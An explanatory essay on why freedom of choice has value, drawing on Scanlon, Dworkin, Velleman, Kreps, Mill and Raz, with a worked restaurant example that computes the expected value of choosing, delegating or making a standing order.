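# Why having choices matters: instrumental, expressive, symbolic and intrinsic value

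## What it is to have a choice, and how a choice can have value

Freedom of choice is the freedom to choose between different options. Moral and political philosophers ask why it matters, economists try to measure how much of it a person has, and both ask what people lose when it is restricted. Few deny that it is useful, since people who choose for themselves tend to get something closer to what they want. The disagreement is over whether it has any other value, and if so, what kind. Much of the vocabulary for this debate comes from the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon's Oxford lectures, *The Significance of Choice* (1986).

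### Making a choice and having one

"Choice" can refer to an act, as in "She made a choice", or to a situation, as in "She had a choice". A person has a choice when several things could happen, some better for her than others, she knows something about them, and which one comes about depends on how she responds. Scanlon tried to explain much of the moral weight of the choices people make through the value of the choices they have.

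A person can have a choice without making one. Scanlon (2013), in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, imagines a gym that is closing down. The owners write to members that anything left in the lockers after 1 April will go to charity. One member reads the notice, plans to fetch his shoes and tennis racquet the following week, and forgets. He never decided to give them up, so he made no choice to lose them, but he did have a choice, and that is a large part of why the owners may dispose of his things. By contrast, someone who clicks "Agree" without reading the software terms has performed an act. But if the small print gave half his lifetime income to Bill Gates, Scanlon doubts that the click would bind him, because nobody in that situation could reasonably be expected to understand that he was agreeing to this. Scanlon concludes from such cases that when a person cannot complain of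 a result, this is mainly because of what other people did to give him the choice, and much less because of anything that went on in his mind.

In one of Scanlon's earlier examples, a town has to dig up hazardous waste and move it. The town does everything anyone could ask to warn and protect people, with fences, signs, sound trucks and letters to every house, but two people still suffer lung damage. One never heard the warnings and went for his usual walk. The other heard them, but out of curiosity she slipped past the guards and climbed the fence. The town took equal care over both, yet most people feel that the second brought the injury on herself in a way the first did not. Scanlon admitted that a theory built on the value of having a choice does not capture this feeling. In a later article, he responded to the related worry that explicit consent has a moral force of its own. He argued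 that people insist on a conscious act of will when the stakes are very high, as in marriage, because nothing less protects them well enough. This explains why marriages call for vows, but it does less to explain why people see the two injuries differently.

That dispute is about consent and responsibility. The question of why people want choices at all concerns having a choice rather than making one, because a person can want options before she has picked any of them.

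### Option sets and outcomes

The alternatives open to a person at a given moment make up her *option set*, which economists also call a menu or an opportunity set. The *outcome* is what actually happens.

Suppose a restaurant is serving fish, stew and curry. If a diner orders for herself, her option set is {fish, stew, curry} and the outcome is whichever dish she is served. She has a choice because the outcome depends on what she says. If she said "fish", she would get fish, and if she said "curry", she would get curry. Now suppose her companion orders for her without asking. The kitchen still cooks all three dishes, but she would get the same one whatever she said. Leaving aside the possibility of walking out, her option set now has only one member. Dowding (1992) makes the general point in a note in *Choice*: people would hardly call a set of options a choice for someone who will get no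 opportunity to choose among them.

In an arrangement between these two, the diner is free either to order or to tell her companion to order for her. She then still has a choice, with a fourth option ("whatever he picks"), and if she takes it, the meal depends indirectly on her response. Scanlon points out that people can differ in how they value having a choice about whether to choose. Whether the companion took over or she let him matters a good deal for what follows.

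How much choice a person appears to have depends on how their options are listed. Alternatives, as Dowding uses the word, exclude one another, so that taking one means forgoing the rest, while options need not. Schmidt (2025), in *Do we have too much choice?*, compares Clara, who can have a family or a career, with Sylvia, who can have a family, a career, or both. Sylvia has more choice, and a list of exclusive alternatives must include "both" as a third member to reflect this. The level of detail matters too. Schmidt's César can choose between one bottle of red and one of white, and his Tatiana between two large wine cellars. Each can be described as having two options, but any sensible comparison would describe the options in the same units for both people, which gives Tatiana far more.

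Writers also differ on what makes an alternative "open". For some, it is open if no obstacle created by other people or society stands in the way. For others, including Schmidt, the person must actually be able to take it. On Schmidt's reading, a very hot curry is not open to a diner who physically cannot swallow it, even if nobody forbids her to order it.

### Instrumental, intrinsic and constitutive value

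Being able to order is good for the diner, perhaps because she will get a dish she likes. Getting that dish may be good because she will enjoy her evening. If we keep asking why each thing is good, we must eventually reach something that is good for its own sake. Such a thing has *intrinsic value*, while something that is good for the sake of something else has *extrinsic value*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces the distinction through a similar series of questions.

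*Instrumental value*, the value something has as a means, is the best-known kind of extrinsic value. It is not the only kind, although many philosophers write as though it were. If good health is valuable, a test result showing that a patient is healthy is also welcome, even though it only indicates her health and does nothing to cause it. Choice may sometimes be valuable in a similar way, for what it indicates about the person who has it or uses it.

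Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, separate the value a thing has because of its internal properties from the value it has as an end, for its own sake, which they call final value. People who dispute whether freedom of choice is intrinsically valuable normally mean final value, and so does Schmidt. A means can be valuable without serving any particular purpose its owner already has in mind. Money is useful to someone who does not yet know what she will want to buy, and the philosopher Ian Carter calls this kind of value non-specific.

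Something has *constitutive value* when it is valuable as part of something else that is valuable. Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, illustrates this by comparing two utilitarians. Jeremy Bentham held that only pleasant feeling makes a life go well. For a follower of his, autonomy (here, running one's life by one's own most cherished values) is valuable only for the pleasure it produces, so any other source of equal pleasure would do as well. John Stuart Mill, as Darwall reads him, thought autonomy was one part of happiness, so someone who loses it loses some of her happiness, however pleasant her days are.

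Another constitutive argument appeals to agency, the capacity to act on one's own account. Schmidt takes it from the philosopher Tom Hurka, who argues that being an agent requires being able to reject options, and a person with no alternatives has nothing to reject. If agency is valuable for its own sake, then choice seems to be too. This follows only if rejecting alternatives is part of what agency is. People also need oxygen to be agents, but nobody thinks oxygen is part of agency. Schmidt therefore calls the link between choice and agency conceptual, and distinguishes it from the psychological evidence that a sense of control may protect people against depression.

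### What is good for a person, and how others should treat her

All of these kinds of value could count toward how well someone's life goes, but how other people have reason to treat her is a separate question. Darwall illustrates the difference with a family meal. When a small child protests against eating a healthy food, her parents may give the protest little or no independent weight and consider only her welfare, including how unpleasant she will find the food. Now suppose she comes home in middle age and they urge her, over her protests, to eat her broccoli. They have thought carefully, allowed for how much making her own decisions contributes to her well-being, and still concluded that she will be better off eating it. Darwall says that they would almost certainly be mistaken, but that the main thing wrong is their failure to respect her authority to demand that they leave the decision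 to her.

Benefits and claims also add up differently. Darwall imagines someone who could interfere with A's choice and thereby shock B into not interfering with C's. If non-interference is simply a good outcome, neither course is better, because one interference happens either way. But if A has a claim to be left alone, this person has a reason not to interfere with A, even though B will then interfere with C.

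Like Darwall, Scanlon thinks that people have claims to choice, and that the demand for choice and the demand for welfare are independent and can conflict. But he bases these claims on the reasons people have to want outcomes to depend on their responses. Because those reasons are good, people can reasonably reject social arrangements that deny them such choices when providing them would be easy. Darwall bases the claims on the authority that free and rational persons have over one another, and he denies that this authority derives from the value of anything they might want. So a person with little to gain from a choice may still have a good claim to it on Darwall's account, but has a weak one on Scanlon's unless the choice is of a kind that matters to people generally.

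### Holding the result fixed

We can find out which of these values is present in a given case by imagining the same end result without the choice and asking what would be lost. This resembles an older test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed finding out what is good in itself by asking which things would still be good if they existed in complete isolation.

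Suppose that the diner would have ordered the stew, but her companion orders it for her without asking. She gets the same stew at the same price and likes it just as much, so ordering for herself would have been no better as a way of getting the dish she wanted that evening. If she has still lost something, it must be another kind of value. The choice of dish no longer reflects her taste or judgment, which matters if she wanted it to; Scanlon calls the value of having it do so *demonstrative*. If the other adults at the table all ordered for themselves, passing her over may mark her as less competent than they are, and Scanlon calls the value of avoiding that *symbolic*. A reader of Mill might add that she has lost a small part of running her own life. Darwall would say that her companion owed her the decision, whether or not she minds. It is also possible that she has lost nothing, and for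 many dinners that seems right.

The test stipulates that the dishes match, but when the waiter arrives nobody knows that they will. A companion guessing blindly among the three would pick the stew one time in three. So the choice may have had considerable instrumental value beforehand, even if there was no instrumental loss on the evening when the companion guessed right.

The other difficulty is deciding how much to count as the end result. Dowding denies that increasing choice is valuable in itself, but allows one sense in which choice has such value, because deciding helps people discover their own preferences. A diner who chooses between the stew and the curry may learn something about herself that a diner who is simply served does not. If only the dish is held fixed, the served diner misses this benefit, which makes choice appear to have value beyond its outcomes. But what the first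 diner learns is a further consequence of choosing that will improve her next dinner, so by the definitions above its value is instrumental. The test isolates non-instrumental value only if the later effects are held fixed along with the dish, so that only the choosing and what it means to the people involved can vary.

People who apply the test to the same case will give different answers. Some drivers feel a real loss when the law, or even a brief buzzer, pushes them to wear a seat belt, while Scanlon thinks the loss is trivial and prefers the constrained choice. He therefore distinguishes the value of a choice to a particular person from its "normalized" value. The first depends on her own values and how well she is likely to choose. The second is the rough standard people use when they argue about laws and institutions and cannot know each individual. On the normalized scale, it is very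 important to choose one's own clothes and the people one lives with, and much less important to make those choices for others, though a few people would disagree.

Scanlon says that his three categories of reasons for valuing choice, which are instrumental (he also calls these predictive), demonstrative and symbolic, may overlap and that there may be others. In 2013 he repeated that he was open to further types of reason. The overlap is easy to see in his examples. Someone who wants to choose his own career wants it to express what he cares about, which is a demonstrative reason, and would also feel humiliated if his family chose it for him, which is a symbolic one. *The concise argument*, an editorial in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, also lists three accounts of why choice matters to patients. Two of them are Scanlon's instrumental and symbolic reasons. The third is that people make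 their lives their own by choosing. This is close to demonstrative value but not quite the same, because a patient can take charge of her treatment without caring whether it expresses anything about her.

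## How choosing for oneself leads to better outcomes

The instrumental value of choice comes mainly from what the chooser knows. A diner wants her dish to match what she feels like eating when it arrives. The cook knows far more about the food, but the diner knows things about herself that he does not, such as what she had for lunch. If she orders for herself, that knowledge helps determine what she eats. Scanlon also calls this value "predictive" because a person's response to the menu predicts what will satisfy her later.

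The benefit comes from the information in her response, not from the mere act of selecting. If she rolled a die to pick her dish, she would still have three options, but the meal would suit her only by luck.

### The value of a free choice

Suppose the diner arrives at the restaurant in one of three moods. The table gives the probability of each mood and how many points of enjoyment she would get from each dish in that mood.

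| Mood | Probability | Fish | Stew | Curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish mood | 0.5 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Curry mood | 0.3 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Stew mood | 0.2 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Average | | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.6 |

If she has to place a standing order before she knows her mood, she should pick the fish, which gives her 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.7 points on average. The stew scores almost as well, because she never dislikes it much. If she instead orders at the table, knows her mood and makes no mistakes, she gets 10 points from the fish half the time, 10 from the curry on 30% of evenings and 9 from the stew on the rest, an average of 9.8. Choosing at the table therefore gives her 3.1 more points an evening, on average, than the standing order.

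In general, let M be the menu and let u(x) be how much the diner will enjoy dish x, which depends on her mood. Let E be the average over moods, weighted by their probabilities. The best standing order is worth max E[u(x)], and a faultless free choice is worth E[max u(x)], where x ranges over the dishes in M. The best standing order is the dish with the highest average enjoyment across moods, while a faultless free choice picks the best dish in each mood. The free choice can never be worth less, because the best dish in any given mood is at least as good as the standing order. The two values are equal when the same dish is best in every mood, as for a diner who always wants fish.

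The formula gives value to options that a person ends up not taking. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, discusses Jill, a new graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. Economists have usually valued a set of options by its best member, which implies that Jill is as well off with engineering as her only possible career as she is choosing it from a wide range. If her preferences are fixed and known, it is hard to see how the unchosen careers help her get what she wants. But before she decides, Jill may be unsure whether she would prefer teaching, and then having both careers open helps her. The economist Burton Weisbrod described a similar idea, which he called option value, in 1964. Kenneth Arrow later used the probability-weighted version to measure freedom, and Nehring (1999) worked out the conditions under which someone's preferences between menus amount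 to maximising it.

### Why the value is conditional and relative

The figure of 9.8 depends on the diner knowing her own mood, understanding the menu and acting on both. For this reason, Scanlon calls the instrumental value of choice *conditional*. In his restaurant example, it depends on how much he knows about the cuisine and on his state when he orders, such as whether he is drunk or too eager to impress his companions with his French.

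The value of choosing also depends on when the diner has to choose. If she must order a week ahead, without knowing what mood she will be in, she can expect no better than 6.7, however well she reasons. With partial knowledge, she can expect something between 6.7 and what she would get if she knew her mood exactly. Suppose she can tell a week ahead whether she will be in a curry mood, but cannot tell a fish mood from a stew mood. Her best plan is to order curry if she will be in a curry mood and fish otherwise, which gives her an expected 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8.

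Mistakes at the table also reduce the value of having a choice. A dish picked at random from the three gives her 5.97 points on average, which is worse than always having the fish. If she does not know the cuisine and in effect picks at random 40% of the time, she can expect 0.6 × 9.8 + 0.4 × 5.97, or about 8.27 points.

Scanlon's other point is that the instrumental value of choice is *relative*, because it depends on how reliable the other ways of settling the matter are. When he goes to an exotic restaurant with sophisticated friends, he may be more likely to get a meal he enjoys if one of them orders for him. Suppose the diner has a friend like this, who can read her mood and who picks at random only 10% of the time. If the friend orders, she can expect about 9.42 points. Ordering for herself is then worth 1.57 points more than the standing order but 1.15 points less than letting her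 friend order. Her abilities and the menu are the same in both comparisons, so it makes little sense to ask for the instrumental value of her choice without saying what would happen if she did not have it.

The friend does so well because he knows the food and can tell what she feels like eating. If he knew the food perfectly but had no idea about her mood, he could do no better than the standing order, and she should ignore his offer. She might also benefit from his expertise while still ordering for herself. If he explained the dishes and this halved her rate of random picks to 20%, she could expect about 9.03, and so get most of the gain from letting him order. An official who makes one decision for thousands of strangers may understand the options very well, but rarely knows what each of them wants.

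These figures are what the choice is really worth to the diner, which Scanlon notes may differ from the value a person puts on it. A diner who thinks she never makes mistakes will value ordering for herself at 9.8 and turn down a friend who would have chosen better for her.

### Kreps on wanting a larger menu

In the dinner example we specified the moods and their probabilities. In real life an observer cannot see them, and the person may never have listed them. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), the economist David Kreps asked whether such uncertainty would show up in the menus a person prefers. He considered someone who picks a menu now and a single item from it later, as when people book a restaurant on Monday and order on Friday.

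If a diner already knows what she will want, a restaurant that serves both fish and curry is worth exactly as much to her as the better of a fish restaurant and a curry restaurant. Our diner instead values the fish restaurant at 6.7, the curry restaurant at 4.6 and the one that serves both at 8.8. Kreps asked when it makes sense to prefer a combined menu to each of its parts.

He made three assumptions about how she ranks menus, where the number of possible items is finite:

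- She can compare any two menus, and her comparisons are consistent: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- She likes a menu at least as much as any smaller menu contained in it.
- If adding certain items to a menu makes it no better in her eyes, then adding them to a larger menu that contains the first one makes that no better either.

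The last assumption is the least obvious. Suppose that adding an omelette to a menu with stew on it makes no difference to her. The natural explanation is that she would never choose the omelette over the stew. If so, she would not choose it from a menu with both stew and curry either, so adding it to that menu should also make no difference.

Kreps proved that someone's ranking meets these conditions exactly when it can be described in the following way. There is a list of possible future tastes, which economists call subjective states. For each taste s, every item x has a utility U(x, s). She ranks menus by

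V(M) = Σ max U(x, s),

which takes the best item on the menu for each taste and adds up the results. This is the dinner formula with each probability already multiplied into the utilities. So anyone whose ranking satisfies the three conditions behaves as if she is uncertain about her future tastes and wants to be ready for all of them.

One way to prove this is to construct the tastes from her ranking of menus. Each menu that any further item would improve is assigned a taste on which she wants everything missing from that menu and nothing on it. With suitable weights on these tastes, the totals reproduce her ranking. The theorem is therefore only about how she behaves, since these artificial tastes need not resemble anything she would recognise as a mood.

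The theorem also does not show that larger menus are better for people. Its second assumption is that they are never worse, and Kreps did not try to derive it. He showed that if a person's ranking of menus meets all three assumptions, she can be understood as wanting more options for instrumental reasons. Someone who valued options for their own sake might meet the assumptions too, so we cannot infer from the ranking alone that her reasons are instrumental.

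Her ranking also doesn't reveal how likely she thinks each taste is. Suppose we lower the probability of the diner's fish mood from 0.5 to 0.2 and multiply the value of each dish in that mood by 2.5, to 25, 15 and 5. We also raise the probability of the stew mood from 0.2 to 0.5 and multiply its values by 0.4. Every menu is worth the same as before. A person who seldom craves fish but craves it intensely will therefore pick the same menus as one who craves it often and mildly. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, addresses this problem by letting preferences between menus vary with circumstances that an observer can see. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, instead let people choose between menus of lotteries, and showed that this richer information makes the set of possible tastes unique, which it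 is not in Kreps's model.

A preference for flexibility helps a person only if she has a good idea of what she will want. A diner who forgets that she is sometimes in the mood for stew will think that adding it to a menu of fish and curry makes no difference, when it raises the menu's value from 8.8 to 9.8. Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, combine people's choices of menu with their later choices from those menus, and identify when the two match, meaning that a person correctly anticipated what she would choose. They also describe the case in which she completely overlooks some tastes that she later has.

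### Dworkin's case against more options

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982, 1988) that people can have good reasons to prefer fewer options, and that not all of these reasons depend on their choosing badly. His argument challenges Kreps's second assumption, which seems like common sense because people can leave an extra option unused.

One reason is that comparing options takes time and effort, and a person who could have decided otherwise may have to answer for the result. Dworkin's examples include prenatal testing. Parents who can learn that a fetus has a congenital condition, and can legally end the pregnancy, face a decision that earlier parents did not. Many people would find it terrible to have to make that decision, and others can now hold the parents responsible for whatever they decide. Foster says in a footnote that a larger set of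 options gives more opportunity only on the presumption that the added options are worth having and that the extra burdens of deciding do not outweigh the benefits.

For consumer goods, the evidence on how serious these drawbacks are is mixed. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd's 2010 review of 50 studies found that, on average, giving people more options had almost no effect, though it helped in some studies and hurt in others. Such studies mostly measure short-term reactions to shopping decisions, so they are not much help in understanding choices like the parents'.

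The common-sense view also assumes that people will manage to ignore options they do not want. Suppose the restaurant adds liver, which our diner would not enjoy at all in any mood. This makes no difference if she always chooses correctly. But if she still picks at random 40% of the time, now from four dishes, the value of ordering for herself falls from 8.27 to about 7.67. Some people foresee this problem and prefer fewer options. For example, someone trying to stop drinking may pick a café that does not serve alcohol. Dekel and colleagues allow for such preferences, which they call preferences for commitment, by dropping the assumption that more options are never worse.

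Dworkin's more surprising claim is that extra options can harm even people who never make mistakes. *Against the Right to Die*, by the philosopher J. David Velleman, gives the clearest statement of this part of the argument, building on Dworkin and on the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*. Schelling was interested in negotiations. Suppose a union leader has no authority to accept less than a 4% pay rise, and the company would rather pay 4% than face a strike. It will offer 4%. If the members then authorise their leader to accept 2%, the company can offer 2%, and the leader may find accepting better than striking. She has made the best choice open to her, yet she would have done better without the extra option.

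Other examples involve different kinds of pressure. A night cashier in a shop may not want to be able to open the safe, because it would be wise to open it if somebody pointed a gun at him, and that makes him worth robbing. Velleman also describes a dinner invitation. Before it arrives, the guest is absent from the host's table by default. Afterwards, she must either attend or refuse, and she may reasonably accept while still wishing that nobody had asked her. A teacher who offers a student extra lessons implies that he is falling behind, which may damage his confidence so much that he comes to need them.

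Velleman uses these cases to argue against giving patients a legal right to euthanasia. He assumes for the sake of argument that patients would choose it only when it benefited them, given their situation. But a patient who has this option can no longer go on living by default. Others may see her survival as her own decision and expect her to justify it, and she might come to prefer death to living with that expectation. He accepts that other patients would have good reason to welcome the option, but he thinks it is difficult to offer it to them without also offering it to people whom the offer would harm.

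A further objection applies to options given to everyone. John Rawls thought that people designing a just society would want the most extensive basic liberties, partly because nobody has to use a liberty he does not want. According to Green's (2012) course notes, *Dworkin on choice*, Dworkin replied that a person can decline to use a liberty and still object to other people having it. For example, someone who would never pollute a river can be worse off if everyone is free to pollute it.

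Defenders of choice can reply that in many of these cases the person did not get a larger option set. The guest's original set contained "be absent without having refused". The invitation replaced this with "attend" and "be absent after refusing". Since the new set does not contain the old one, Kreps's assumption does not apply, and the example does not refute it. This reply works, but it makes the assumption much less useful. An offer of a new option nearly always changes something else as well, such as what others expect of us. If every such change means that the new set does not contain the old one, we can seldom use the assumption to decide whether to welcome a new option.

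Dworkin's examples show, as he intended, that more choice is not always better, but they do not show that it is usually worse. It makes sense to take away the cashier's key to the safe, but not to give him less say over where he lives or what he eats. When we don't yet know which options will bring pressure with them, the gains in the dinner example are still a good reason to expect more options to help.

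People could also be allowed to decide which options they receive, so that they can turn down burdensome ones in advance. Velleman objects that this often fails for the same reason as before. Asking someone whether she would like an invitation puts her in much the same awkward position as inviting her, and asking the student whether he wants an offer of extra lessons sends him the same message as making the offer. In such cases, a considerate person has to decide without asking. Letting people decide which options they receive works better when the problem is the effort of comparing them. A diner who can say "bring me whatever is good" does not have to study a long menu, but still can if she wants to.

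### Wanting to choose when someone else would choose better

Dworkin's cases are about people who would rather not have an option. The instrumental account also has difficulty explaining the opposite case, in which people want to choose even though they expect a worse result. Suppose the diner knows her friend would order about 1.15 points better for her, but she still wants to order for herself.

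She may have an instrumental reason to order for herself. Perhaps she doubts that her friend knows her tastes as well as he claims, or perhaps she wants to learn the cuisine and expects to learn it by ordering. If one evening's practice taught her to order faultlessly, she would gain about 0.38 points over her friend's choices on each later visit and make up tonight's loss after three more dinners. Real learning is slower, but people who eat out for decades have plenty of time to make up the loss. The same reasoning applies to young people who make decisions that their parents would have made better.

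But these explanations do not cover every case. Scanlon wants to choose the furniture and pictures for his own apartment and to write his own lectures, even though a decorator, an art expert or a talented graduate student might do these things better. He wants to choose his wife's anniversary present, though he admits it would be better to let her choose it if the aim were only to get something she would like. Even in the restaurant, he may order for himself when someone else would pick a better meal, to avoid showing the whole table how little he knows about food and wine.

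The formula omits these reasons because u(x) depends on the dish and the diner's mood, not on who picked the dish. We could add a bonus to every dish she orders herself, and any bonus above 1.15 points would make it rational for her to turn down her friend's help. But the bonus would only measure how much she wants to choose, without explaining why. It would also have to vary a great deal from case to case. For Scanlon, it would be large for the anniversary present and close to zero for the seat belt, and the calculation doesn't explain that difference.

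## How choices express the person who makes them

Scanlon wants to pick his wife's anniversary present himself because a gift he chooses reflects his feelings about her and his thoughts about the occasion. She can see from it how much time he was willing to spend, what he remembers of her tastes, and whether he had the imagination to find something unusual and amusing. She would learn none of this if she bought the same object for herself, which is why the choice has demonstrative value for Scanlon.

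The same sort of reason applies to the furniture and pictures in his home, because if a decorator chose them, they would show the decorator's eye for colour. He feels this more strongly about what career to follow, where to work and how to live, although some of his reasons there may also be symbolic.

People sometimes prefer not to choose because of what their choice would express. Suppose that a friend of Scanlon's and a stranger are competing for a job. Scanlon might prefer to have no say, so that everyone can see that the result need not reflect his view of their merits, or how he weighs merit against loyalty. If he had the choice, the stranger could blame favouritism for losing, and the friend could take losing as a sign that Scanlon had a low opinion of him. People would still take the result of a private coin toss as his verdict, so he has to step aside openly.

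### When an outcome reflects the chooser

Scanlon's cases suggest three conditions for an outcome to express a person, though he does not list them himself. The outcome must depend on the person's judgment, the judgment must be her own, and, if she wants to show something to other people, they must be able to tell that it came from her.

A choice expresses a person's qualities to the extent that the outcome depends on them. Suppose a husband's assistant finds a bracelet and sends him a photograph, and he approves it with one tap. He had a choice, because he could have stopped the purchase by refusing. But if he would have approved nineteen out of twenty things the assistant might have sent, his approval shows little except that he was willing to pay. The assistant supplied the taste and the attention to his wife's preferences. The gift would express more of him if he had turned down four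 suggestions because he remembered that she never wears gold.

Now suppose that the husband goes to the shop alone and buys the bracelet because a hypnotist has planted the idea. The purchase depends on his response, but the judgment behind it isn't his. Scanlon says that if he learned that hypnosis had caused one of his own past actions, he would feel like a puppet. But a judgment can be a person's own even if something outside her caused it. The husband's ordinary taste in jewellery also came from outside him, perhaps from his mother. Scanlon's account of moral blame contains a test that allows for this. It requires that a person's action depend on her own critical reflection and that this reflection respond to reasons, but not that the reflection be uncaused. The husband can examine the taste he got from his mother and change his mind about it, which he cannot do with the hypnotist's suggestion.

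Lesser interference leaves a judgment partly one's own. If a jeweller falsely tells the husband that his wife has been admiring the bracelet, buying it still reflects his wish to please her, but not what he knows about her. Prompting has a similar effect. White, writing in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, contrasts wholehearted apologies with begrudging ones made after much prodding. A present bought after three reminders from a sister-in-law is like a begrudging apology.

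Suppose a man spends a week looking for the right present for his wife, and she assumes his assistant bought it. The present reflects him, but she can't see that until somebody corrects her. A similar mistake about the pictures on his own walls would matter much less. Scanlon writes of wanting to demonstrate features of oneself or to see them realised in action, and only demonstrating them needs an audience. Someone who lives alone and never has visitors can still want to decorate her rooms herself.

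### Mill on living in one's own way

For Scanlon, demonstrative value is one of several reasons a person may have for wanting a particular choice. John Stuart Mill made a larger claim, that living by one's own judgment is part of what makes anyone's life go well. He titled the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859) "Of Individuality, as One of the Elements of Well-Being". Mill has already defended the freedom to hold and express opinions, and in this chapter he asks whether people should also be free to act on them, as long as they do so at their own risk.

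Mill argues that people exercise perception, judgment and moral preference only when they make a choice, and that these powers, like muscles, improve only with use. Someone who does a thing because it is the custom gets no practice in telling what is best or in wanting it. Mill allows that the custom may be good and may even suit the person who follows it. He also allows that somebody could be guided along a good path and kept out of harm without ever choosing it, but he asks what such a person would be worth as a human being. This is a version of the test of holding the result fixed, and Mill thinks something is missing even when the path is the same.

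Mill also ties choice to character. He says a person has a character when his desires and impulses are his own, that is, when they express his nature as his own culture has developed and modified it. Someone whose desires are not his own has no more character than a steam engine. Like Scanlon, Mill accepts that a person's desires have outside sources, and requires only that he has made them his own. He concludes that for anyone with a tolerable amount of common sense and experience, his own way of arranging his life is best because it is "his own mode", even though another way might be better in itself.

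Mill's chapter mixes this claim with instrumental ones: people differ too much for one pattern of life to suit them all, and society learns from those who try new ways of living. These reasons would be much weaker if a very good adviser could match each person with the life that suited her best. Even the argument about exercising one's powers could be instrumental, if stronger powers mattered only because they led to better decisions later. But the chapter's title suggests that Mill thought developing and using one's own judgment was part of well-being.

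### Raz on being part author of a life

Many later philosophers discuss Mill's theme as personal autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes autonomy from freedom, which concerns the ability to act without constraints and, on some views, with enough resources to get what one wants. The central idea of Joseph Raz's influential account in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) is that an autonomous person is "part author of his own life" (quoted in Burra 2016, *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*). Whether a life is autonomous depends partly on what it might have been and how it became what it is, so two people could have the same job, home and friends and only one of them be autonomous.

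As Roessler points out in *Autonomy*, people do not freely choose many aspects of their lives, including some of their relationships and the situations they stumble into. Raz asks only that people control their lives to some degree, through successive decisions. He also distinguishes having the capacity for autonomy from achieving it, since someone may have everything she needs to shape her life and still drift. For Raz, the capacity is valuable only because using it is valuable.

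He thinks the capacity has three components. A person needs certain mental abilities, such as reasoning, planning and being aware of herself to some extent. She also needs independence, which means freedom from coercion and manipulation by others, and an adequate range of options.

A person can have enough options and still lack independence, because a manipulator can direct which one she takes without closing off any of them. Raz also holds that two people can face identical options though only one has suffered an invasion of her autonomy, because somebody deliberately closed off her other options while the other person lost his to natural causes. In *Taking Raz Seriously*, Penner stresses this component of autonomy, which he thinks other writers have neglected, and quotes Raz's remark that it shows autonomy to be "in part a social ideal".

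In *Wokół wybranych wątków filozofii moralnej Josepha Raza. Część II*, a Polish essay on Raz's moral philosophy, Polanowska-Sygulska (2025) doubts that his ideal of autonomy still fits the world. She cites critics of social media who argue that platforms choose what users see based on their earlier clicks, so that the users' choices and the platform's choices shape each other, and that companies use data about people's behaviour to steer it. If these critics are right, fewer people are independent than Raz supposed. That would be a problem for his claim that autonomy suits modern industrial societies particularly well, but less clearly for the ideal itself, since the complaint that companies steer people assumes that people should be able to direct themselves.

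Raz uses two imaginary cases to explain what makes a range of options adequate. In one, a man falls into a pit and is stuck there for life. His basic needs are met, but he can make only trivial choices with short-lived effects, such as when to scratch an itch. In the other, a woman shares a desert island with a fierce animal that constantly hunts her. Her life depends on her choices, but staying alive takes all her strength and intelligence, so she can pursue no other aim. Neither is autonomous. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, uses the man in the pit to show that independence is not enough for autonomy. If he fell in by accident, nobody has coerced or manipulated him, yet he still cannot lead his life on his own terms.

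Raz draws several requirements from such cases. A person's options must include some with long-term consequences, such as choices of friends and careers, as well as minor everyday ones. They must be varied enough for her to use, over her life, all the capacities that people have an innate drive to use, including moving about, stimulating the senses, imagining, feeling affection and occupying the mind. She must also be free to leave any of these capacities undeveloped. The need to protect the life she already has must not dictate her choices. If someone threatens to break a pianist's fingers unless he does as he is told, his options are inadequate, even though he could live well without the piano.

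Wall thinks that Raz's requirement of variety is too easy to meet. He says that an Old Order Amish community gives its members ways to use all the capacities on Raz's list, yet clearly does not support autonomy. Raz could reply by adding capacities to the list. A more serious difficulty is that the same drive takes different forms in different people, so a list of general human drives may not be enough to tell whether a particular person has the options she needs.

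Raz also claims that autonomy has value only when people use it to pursue the good, and that they therefore lose nothing that matters when they lose the option to do evil. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that this is too strong, and Wall holds that some people may not have an adequate range of options without immoral ones. Demonstrative value gives the critics some support. A cashier who could easily steal but never does can show that she is honest, and she can't show it this way if her employer makes theft impossible. The employer may still be right to lock the till, but the example suggests that the option to steal had some value to her.

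### Whether a few options are enough

Expressing oneself may seem to require very few options. A woman deciding whether to enter a convent has only two, but her decision may reveal far more about her than a choice among a hundred kinds of toothpaste. Some philosophers go further and hold that autonomy requires only the right kind of psychology, perhaps along with independence from others. Wall imagines a person who has hardly any significant options but happens to live as she would have chosen. Her life already matches what she cares about, so it is not obvious what more options would add.

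Wall replies that although her life fits her values, she did not shape it and so lacks control over it. This reply is convincing if authorship is what matters. Someone who cares only that her life matches her values may not mind lacking that control. Philosophers also disagree about whether authorship requires alternatives.

The objection is right that the number of options matters less than their quality. Wall himself denies that more options always serve autonomy better, partly because some options tempt people away from plans they care about. People also often direct their own lives by closing options off, as when they marry.

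But a few options are enough only if they include something the person cares about. If the only shop in town sells mugs and umbrellas, a husband who gives his wife an umbrella has shown her very little, however long he thought about it. Other people can't easily know in advance which few options would suit him. Mill compares choosing a life to buying a coat, which will fit only if it is made to measure or the buyer has a whole warehouse to choose from. The warehouse has to stock many coats, even though each buyer needs only one, so that different buyers can each find one that fits.

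### Choosing who will choose

Another objection is that choosing a delegate expresses as much as choosing the thing itself. A man who studies the work of fifty decorators and hires the one he most admires has used a good deal of taste, and his home may reflect that taste better than if he had bought the sofa himself. Stepping aside from the decision about the job can also show that Scanlon cares about fairness.

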